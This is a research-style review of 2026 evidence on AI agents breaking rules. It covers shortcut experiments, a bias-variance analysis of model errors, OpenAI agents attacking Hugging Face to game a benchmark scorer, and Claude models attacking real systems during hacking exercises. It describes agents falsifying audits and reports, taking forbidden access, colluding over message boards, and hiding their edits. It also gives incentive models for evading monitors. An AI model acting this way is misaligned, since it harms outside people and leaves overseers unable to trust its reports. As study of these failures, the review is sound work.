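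Examples like this can reach the public through competitions. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which Palisade paid contributors for cases of agents misbehaving and listed "viral potential" among the criteria. Palisade received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. In one winning case, an agent had to audit a list of transactions and pass an automatic check. When the check failed because the agent had flagged too few transactions, the agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000, then edited the total in its report from 0 to 5. This shows that an agent built on o3 can falsify an audit to pass a check, but not how often that happens, because contributors could refine their prompts until the agent misbehaved, as Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge.

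Summerfield and colleagues accept that a capable system with a vague objective could in theory pursue it by harmful means, and for this reason they want experiments with proper controls.

### Seven jobs with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built an experiment that avoids most of these faults. They wrote seven command-line tasks for agents, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a platform team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent has to keep the team's services from slowing down. It can scale the services and request an extension, or use a transfer tool to take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent can submit work under an account that isn't its own, override a maintenance lock to finish releasing software, or disable the cost controls that are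 about to stop a training run.

The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut. The agent comes across both the shortcut and the rules about it in the files and tools of a small simulated workplace. A program then checks the state of that workplace to see whether the agent used the shortcut, so the main result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the agent's reasoning.

Each job had eight versions, most of them differing from a baseline in one respect. Ten models each attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total, and used the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash (17.3% of its runs) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (16.7%) accounted for most of these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used the shortcut, and none of the other six models used it in more than 6.5% of runs. Three jobs produced 73 of the 86 cases: the budget job, the software release, and an analysis that had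 to be finished before its machine was decommissioned.

Changing the setting affected the rate as follows:

| Change | Compared with | Effect on shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Official route open | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Shortcut forbidden | +6.2 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | Rules clear | +4.8 |
| Task described as critical | Ordinary stakes | 0.0 |
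| Existential framing added | Critical task without it | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Permitted shortcut useful | −7.6 |

The overall rate of 5.1% combines very different situations. The figures imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so the agent did nothing wrong. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in about 2% of runs. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route, the rate rose to nearly 18% (37 of 210). The instrumental account predicts this increase, as well as the sharp drop when a permitted shortcut no longer helped with the job.

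Raising the stakes had no effect, but this is only weak evidence against that account. A stronger drive to finish should make an agent more likely to break a rule only if doing so improves its chance of finishing. The official route was open in those versions, and agents with an open route finished 98.9% of their jobs, so the shortcut could add almost nothing. In terms of the earlier inequality, $(b-a)\,s > w$, the difference $b-a$ was close to zero, so increasing $s$ could hardly matter. The experiment had no version that combined high stakes with a blocked route, where a stronger drive to finish should make the most difference.

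The records of the 86 cases show agents trying to do their jobs. A review that used language models as coders classified 83 of the cases as deliberate shortcuts towards the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the rules or a document describing the limits before taking the shortcut. Two agents, for example, were each still 500 credits short after doing everything the procedure allowed. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

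Some agents also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't conclude that the model meant to deceive anyone, and they found no evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

Clearer instructions helped here too, but less completely than in the shutdown tests. A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three most affected jobs, with the official route always blocked. The agents used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agents to report obstacles, spelling out the forbidden step in the prompt, and giving them an accepted way to record that they were stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped using the shortcut, while Gemini 3 Flash still used it in at least 3 of 9 runs under each change. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded that it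 was stuck, but only after it had overridden the maintenance lock and finished the release.

Confusion about priorities therefore explains part of the behaviour but can't easily explain all of it, because in several of the remaining runs the agent acknowledged the rule before breaking it.

These are the best-controlled results on premise 3, though they come from short jobs with no live users and no irreversible consequences. Agents rarely wrote that they suspected a test, but they may have suspected one without writing it down. The harm was also small, and a model that takes another team's credits when it is stuck might still refuse to do something dangerous. Even with the official route blocked, agents avoided the shortcut in more than four-fifths of runs. The experiment supports the claim that some current models are more likely to use forbidden means when they meet an obstacle, but it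 doesn't establish how much harm they would accept to get past one.

### Consistent and inconsistent failure

The same agent, given the same job, may break a rule on one attempt and obey it on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask what this inconsistency implies about more capable systems. Such a system might fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by doing things that serve no goal at all. To measure the difference, they ran models many times on the same question and split the error into two parts:

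$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its attempts scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if the attempts scatter around the right answer.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, inconsistency accounted for a larger share of their errors. Even on a single question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy. Averaging many attempts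 reduced the variance, but an agent usually can't average actions it has already taken.

From this, Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. A paperclip maximiser's errors all serve the same goal, so each harmful step builds on the last. Inconsistent errors don't accumulate this way, so the damage depends mainly on what the agent controls when it fails, as in the file deletions of 2026. The damage can still be catastrophic. In an example from the accompanying blog post, an AI running a nuclear power plant gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

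RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that error-incoherence is only a ratio, so a system that almost never errs could score high on it and still be extremely good at pursuing goals that people don't want. RobertM also argues that the results on model size mostly contradict the paper's claim, since larger Gemma 3 models were more consistent on four of the five groups of questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the finding about long reasoning may reflect the questions and not the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers seem plausible than a short one can.

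The measure can even classify purposeful rule-breaking as incoherent. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut on a fraction $p$ of its attempts at a job. If we count a shortcut as 1 and its absence as 0, and the right outcome is always 0, the average squared error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The inconsistent share is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p$$

At $p = 0.18$, about the rate of rule-breaking in *Instrumental Choices* when the official route was blocked, 82% of the error counts as incoherent. Yet each time it broke the rule, the agent may have read the rule, tried the official route, and then broken the rule in order to finish. One attempt that stays on course for long enough is sufficient to cause an accident. A reply to RobertM on behalf of the incoherence study concedes that the study measured consistency across attempts, not whether the errors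 within one attempt fit together, and that some of the writing overstated the implications.

Hägele and colleagues note that their tasks had well-defined right answers, and they don't believe the goals were meaningfully misspecified. This is the paper's most important limit for the accident argument. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. Greater capability should reduce the first, along with the variance, but not the second. They worry that the second would come to dominate the error where developers train on a badly chosen objective. For example, a model that has learned to pass tests by any available means would make that mistake more reliably as its other abilities improved.

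## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: a test score pursued into other companies' systems

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had trained models that often tried to pass tests by any means available. In July, about 700 agents running on these models attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to pass a test. No person asked for the attack, and the agents' records contain no sign that they valued harming Hugging Face for its own sake. The attack was therefore an accident in the broad sense that includes recklessness. It is the best-documented real case supporting premises 1 to 3 of the accident argument.

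Two accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds details. The other account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI working with the records of about 1,300 agents. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern, and they couldn't run the main model. Most of the evidence about the causes therefore comes from OpenAI.

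### An exam with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by using one particular weakness in its target program. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It kept the agents in closed environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. About 95% of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to the public.

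On July 8 one agent concluded that the weakness in its target could not give it the flag. It had noticed other agents working in parallel, and it left a request for help where they could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on this improvised message board. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They bypassed a series of limits, reached the company's production systems, and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, and OpenAI realised a week later that its own agents were responsible.

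OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and one internal team saw some of the messages late that month. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop.

Much of the trouble came from tasks that no model could do. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So a never-solved task was far more likely to come up there than one that some model had solved:

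$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken through the intended weakness. That is more than the 22% that were never solved, perhaps because models earned credit on some of the programs by another route. Either way, the agents responded to a blocked route much as those in *Instrumental Choices* did.

Premise 1, that the stated goal differs from the intended one, holds here because of the models' earlier training rather than the prompt. The prompt was fairly clear: it told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. But some of the scores OpenAI had used to train the models had rewarded the behaviour that the prompt forbade. The agents understood the restriction and discussed it at length, then put enormous effort into getting around it. A model behaves this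 way when its training has rewarded behaviour that its instructions forbid.

### The scorer the agents imagined

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have submitted their flags that first night and received full marks.

They didn't, because they had read the benchmark's published paper and code. These describe a second check, on whether the agent obtained the flag through the intended weakness, and the agents assumed that OpenAI's scorer ran it too. An agent that had already seen its flag by cheating called itself "poisoned", since it expected the scorer to find the cheating in its record and disqualify it. Over the next several days, hundreds of agents looked for ways to disguise cheating as an honest solution. Some tried to replace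 the target programs with easier ones, some tried to interfere with the scorer, and others tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face began as part of this effort, because agents hoped that material stored there would show them how the scorer worked. None of these efforts could raise their scores. OpenAI calls the episode a failed attempt to game the evaluation, and notes that many agents kept attacking days after they had found the right flag.

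The agents imagined a scorer closer to what OpenAI wanted than the one OpenAI had built. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by making the scoring stricter, yet here the agents did more damage because they believed it was strict. A strict check should push an agent towards an honest solution if the task has one. These tasks had none, so the check the agents believed in ruled out the easy cheat and left only harder ones.

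Their position also fits Tarsney's point that an agent with little chance of success has little to lose by taking risks. Poisoned agents thought their chances were close to zero, and several agreed to experiments that would likely end their runs but from which the others might learn something. One of them, with a large budget unspent, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

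### How training came to reward this

OpenAI says four patterns contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It attributes the first three at least partly to training.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the setup to get the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a certain time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward. OpenAI hadn't meant to make that task impossible to complete honestly, and says faults like this are hard to avoid at the scale of its training. When it reviewed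 the records of a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as the run went on.

In September the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, gave the same explanation for the incidents of the preceding months. If the scoring program doesn't notice a cheat, he wrote, "it pays out anyway, and such cheats become more likely next time". Experiments support this mechanism. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that nearly all the models its team trained in flawed environments began to exploit the flaws. In some cases a model found the exploit by chance, was rewarded for it, and then used it more and more.

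A monitor that penalises cheating helps only up to a point. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for finishing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. A simplified version shows why impossible tasks are so troublesome. Let finishing a task earn 1 point and getting caught cost $k$ points. An honest attempt succeeds with probability $h$ and a cheat with probability $c$, and the monitor catches a cheat with probability $d$. Cheating then pays better on average when $c - dk > h$, which is to say when

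$$d < \frac{c-h}{k}$$

If $c = 0.6$ and $k = 2$, then on a task where honest work succeeds half the time, cheating is the better strategy only if the monitor catches fewer than 5% of cheats. On an impossible task, $h$ is zero and the threshold rises to 30%. A monitor that catches 20% of cheats would therefore train the agent to be honest on ordinary tasks and to cheat on impossible ones.

Developers could also reward the agent for stopping. If an agent earns half a point for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, the threshold on impossible tasks falls back to 5%. OpenAI plans something like this, with graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But to grade those reports correctly, OpenAI would have to know which tasks are impossible, and it knew only that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. If the graders reward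 every report of impossibility, models will learn to give up on tasks that are merely hard, and OpenAI wants persistent models to solve hard problems.

Baum adds that training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade it, which lowers $d$, so more training may make the agent less safe. Baum also points out that an agent that can tell safety training from task training may learn to respect the rules only during safety training. Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking found a similar split between chat and agent work.

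Persistence made these problems worse. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to end up on the message board. It had trained models to share work through an official tool, and it believes that agents generalised from this to unofficial channels. It then found unofficial channels in its training records too. During the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

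To illustrate an adopted goal, OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. The agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

These explanations are plausible, and OpenAI had access to millions of records when it wrote them. But it hasn't published a comparison with a similar model trained without the faulty rewards, so nobody outside the company can say how much each pattern contributed. The technical report also calls the incident an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. That fairly describes the July incident, but the report's own training examples suggest that the individual conditions were common.

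### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Most had several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. A quarter were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

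The two accounts differ on which motive mattered most. OpenAI says that agents looking up solutions online were a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the scorer was more important, and their classifier identified it as the main motive for about 60 of the 100, against about 30 for solutions or earlier records. Their view fits the circumstances better, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. But Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, as the classifier. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable.

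Many agents wrote plainly that the attack was outside their task, so misunderstood instructions can't explain their behavior. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another acknowledged that it was going beyond the intended scope but carried on, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it."

A few agents held back. Wijk and colleagues describe one that read about the attack on the board, judged it malicious and decided not to take part. OpenAI quotes another's response to what it saw: "clearly unethical. We won't." A third kept using its unauthorised access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). The agent that vetoed it had itself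 made one of the discoveries that made the break-in at Hugging Face possible, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's servers.

These exceptions were rare. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some wrote that it wasn't their task, and others that there was no user to tell.

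In the earlier inequality for taking without asking, $w$ is the weight an agent gives to what people want. For these agents it was above zero but usually too small to matter once they could no longer succeed honestly. It also varied between copies of the same model working on the same benchmark, probably in part because of what each agent read on the board.

### Instrumental convergence, or a habit of cheating

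On one reading, this is what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents' goal was only to pass a test, but they sought things that would help with almost any goal. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access, information and credentials that "might be instrumentally useful to the collective". One agent remarked that the group had "diverged" from the original exercise. Nobody gave the agents these subgoals, and agents with different targets adopted the same ones.

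The agents' behaviour partly matches Bostrom's list of five convergent means. They acquired resources, and they built better tools and shared them. But they showed no general drive to survive, since some ended their own runs for the benefit of others. They also didn't protect their original goals, which many dropped soon after reading messages from strangers. A defender of Bostrom's thesis can explain why some agents ended their runs, because an agent that expects to fail has no further use for its own survival. The dropped goals are harder to explain, because the theory describes an agent that is determined to maximise its goal, and these agents let strangers' messages replace theirs. An agent like this may still be just as dangerous to a company whose servers are in its way.

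The most active coordinator before the attack hoped that Hugging Face's systems might connect to the target programs, but it seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent to look found no connection. That suggests it wanted access as a means and dropped it when it stopped being useful, as the agents in *Instrumental Choices* mostly did. There is some evidence the other way. On July 13 agents obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's own services, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine what use, if any, the agents made of them.

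The rival reading is that OpenAI had trained in a habit of cheating and could train it out again. This explains why the agents focused so much on a scorer, and why they reasoned constantly about fooling automated checks but only rarely about deceiving people. Their stated aims seldom went beyond passing the test and helping one another. The strongest evidence for this reading is that the behavior changed so much with the setting, since a deep drive for power should be harder to switch off. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products.

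A hundredfold drop is less reassuring when many agents run at once. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting an intrusion. Some of them almost certainly will. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the probability that at least one does so is still

$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

These figures are invented and assume that the agents act independently. But in July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and once one found a way in, hundreds of others followed. At the lower rate, though, few others might join an agent that started an intrusion, and much of the damage in July depended on collaboration.

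The learned habit of cheating explains the origin of the behaviour better than convergence does. But it doesn't explain why agents that had learned to cheat on software tasks and social media posts looked for other people's credentials, unless credentials are useful for cheating on almost any task. That is the convergence thesis on a small scale. The incident therefore supports premise 3 for goals that last as long as a task, but gives little support to the idea that these models sought power for some purpose of their own.

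The readings lead to different predictions about whether retraining will work. If the problem is a narrow habit, better graders should remove it, but if it comes from strong pursuit of difficult goals, it should return in new forms whenever the model can't reach a goal honestly. The overreach of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved a month after publishing its plans, is a discouraging early result, though it isn't clear how much of the new training that model had received.

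### OpenAI's other incidents

The July attack does not appear to have been an outlier. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of misaligned behaviour by October 16. The earliest was in January and the latest on October 6. May and June accounted for most of them, and months passed before OpenAI found these cases and made them public.

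In one case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete a task during testing. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and spent someone else's money. The model first questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the wallet's details were public, so anyone might steal the funds at any time, and later that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Baum argues that training can favour this kind of motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning, because the model gets more reward when its chain of thought leads it to take the rewarded action than when it leads the model to hold back.

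In another case, a "highly persistent" internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. Its output also questioned several times whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so OpenAI's scoring rewarded part of the intrusion, as Bengio had suggested.

Neither task was a hacking exercise, and Forlini mentions no message board in either case. That counts against the view that the July incident required its whole rare combination of circumstances. The wallet case also involved a relative of a model the public uses, not only the unusually persistent research model. Both cases share with July an obstacle, a doubt about permission, and a decision to go ahead. The October 6 incident looks different. A model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what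 it had found, and it isn't obvious what task that served.

These nineteen incidents don't establish how often such incidents happen. OpenAI chose what to disclose, and its models complete an enormous number of tasks without trouble. It also found most of these cases late, so the true number could be much higher. Since most of them date from the same few months, they may all come from the same faults in training. OpenAI has since stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, which should make incidents of this kind rarer whether or not the models have improved.

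Evidence from other developers is a better test of whether the habit is general. Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents work together on 71 open mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the exploit spread through their shared library over the next 27 minutes. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others objected without human prompting. A column in Newsday reports that by July the UK AI Security Institute had seen attempted cheating in every new model it tested for such behavior. Claude models have gone further than cheating in some incidents.

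So cheating is widespread among current models, and it can spread between agents whether or not their developers meant them to communicate. The evidence that agents will also gain access to outside systems is narrower. In the DeepMind experiment, the flaw was in the grader, so the agents could exploit it without breaking into anything.

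## The Claude incidents: what models do when they can see the harm

Between January and July 2026, Claude models doing hacking exercises attacked people and companies unconnected to the exercises. These attacks were smaller than the one on Hugging Face, but they are better evidence on premise 4, that the system does not stop when the harm is visible. This is because investigators could rerun the models from chosen points in the records, change what the models could see about their victims, and check whether they continued the attack.

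### Four exercises that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth. By then it had searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious.

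In all four cases, the model had to break into a simulated target and retrieve a flag. An outside partner had built the exercises, and Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The prompt writers took that limit for granted, which makes the omission an ordinary case of premise 1.

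Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. Early in a run of almost 1,900 actions, it settled on a plan that required publishing malicious software in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It eventually published the software, and 15 outside machines installed it before the repository removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately test new uploads. Mythos 5 then used login details that one of these machines leaked to enter a security company's live database.

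Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find its flag, searched more widely, and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

The exercise automatically shut down the machine that an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, was targeting. The model went looking for the machine, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

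In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work. The model tried seven more times, but it also broke into an outside system and read one person's private information.

UK AISI's tests in late July differed because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the access was meant to let agents download tools. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The tenth was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

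In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The institute had misconfigured some of the prompts, which led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its limits. That fits the pattern of agents breaking rules when they can't complete a task honestly. But the misconfiguration can't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the agent acted the same way when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

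### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly written that the internet they were using was simulated, so they appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. If so, the incidents would resemble the file deletions of 2026 and have no bearing on premise 4, because a model can't ignore harm it doesn't recognize.

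Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September. It conceded that its July conclusions had been too firm, because they relied only on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It now identifies two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.

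Part of the evidence for bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such a sign in only about 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of a simulation in 72%, and didn't address whether the system was real in the rest.

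Some of that gap is reasonable. Mythos 5 knew from its prompt that it was in an exercise with no internet access, and the fresh copies didn't. Suppose a model begins 99% sure that everything is simulated, and that each sign of the real internet is four times as likely if the internet is real. After $n$ independent signs, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} = \frac{1}{99}\times 4^n$$

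After one sign, the chance that the internet is real is only about 4%, so the model would be right to discount that sign. After five signs, the chance is about 91%. These figures are invented, and the signs may not be independent, because a very faithful simulation would produce all of them. Still, the model should have become more doubtful that the internet was simulated as such signs accumulated.

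As Mythos 5 carried out its plan, it became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged a possible effect in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to around 15% by about action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the malicious software, around action 1,400.

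The answers also varied with things that had no bearing on the truth. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% of the time when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and asserted that there was no risk. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that estimate a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

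None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew the truth and hid it. Anthropic found no explicit sign of dishonesty in the model's chain of thought. While Mythos 5 was writing that the environment was simulated, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text sometimes indicated that it was real. But the output of these tools can be false, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive.

### Rerunning Mythos 5 with the evidence changed

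Anthropic ran an experiment that depends less on the model's own account of its beliefs, because it changes the evidence and looks at what the model does next. Anthropic chose two points in the Mythos 5 record. At action 58 the model was looking around and had done nothing harmful, and at action 67 it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. Anthropic edited or inserted a single step in the record before each point to make the results look more clearly real or more clearly simulated. It then let the model take five more turns, with another Claude model inventing the results of its commands.

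At action 67, adding evidence of a real system raised from about 11% to 88% the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real, but the edits made no clear difference to its actions. It took actions outside its exercise in about 45% of reruns from action 67, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system, pointed to a simulation, or was absent. In one rerun it wrote that the target looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

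Anthropic then added one line to a command's output, stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 stopped only when given this unambiguous evidence. It never pursued its original route to publishing the software, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

The earlier inequality for taking without asking can help explain this. There, $s$ was the strength of the pull towards the task, $b - a$ the improvement in the chance of finishing, and $w$ the weight on what people want. If the model thinks there is only a probability $p$ that any real person is affected, it goes ahead when

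$$(b-a)\,s > p\,w$$

At $p = 0.05$, the other person's interests count for a twentieth of what they would if the model were certain. A model that cares a fair amount but convinces itself that $p$ is low will behave like one that hardly cares. This would explain why Mythos 5 stopped when told plainly that the target was real but continued when it only suspected it. It also means the two diagnoses overlap. The bias lowers the model's estimate of the risk, and recklessness is accepting the risk that remains, even a one-in-twenty chance of attacking a stranger.

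A third experiment tested whether Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it had already started. Anthropic reran the model from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a message from the user saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, it never stopped. When the message was the last thing it had read, it stopped in 90% of reruns. That fell to 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, and to 40% when three turns did.

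Three turns is too short for the model to have forgotten the message, which was still in the text it was reading. So the result is evidence against explaining such violations mainly by the length of the run, as OpenAI partly did for its own long-running model. A reminder worked well at the moment of decision, but the model soon went back to what it had been doing. Anthropic found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. However, these reruns all started with the model's earlier behaviour in context, so they can't show how often it would act the same way from scratch.

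### Authorization for one model, luck for another

During the attack, Opus 4.7's chain of thought described a real website and real users, not a simulation. It answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, but also 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorized to access the company's system. It usually assumed that the organisers had made an arrangement with a real company, because the site shared the fictional company's name and was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, it acknowledged every time that it had no permission.

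As expected, making the company look more real barely changed Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% of reruns where Anthropic had inserted a registration record showing an established business. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

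This is a better result than Mythos 5's, because the notice changed the one belief the attack depended on, and the model's behaviour changed with it. Opus 4.7 seems to have taken permission seriously. Its fault was that it rarely considered permission unprompted, and its reasoning questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of reruns. An agent like this can do a lot of damage where there is no such notice.

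The research model stopped by itself in the original incident, which makes its case look the most reassuring, but it backed away in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic started each rerun from the moment the model had recognised the real company and allowed up to ten further actions. The model never backed away when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always did when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. So the model stopped because of evidence that the victim was real, but that evidence was rarely enough on its own.

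A 5.5% chance might still add up over a long run. If every further ten actions offered an independent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions with probability

$$1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 43\%$$

and within 400 actions with probability of about 90%. But if it has settled on a justification and each new decision depends on that justification, the chances aren't independent and it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, by the time the model stopped in the real incident it had already broken into somebody's system.

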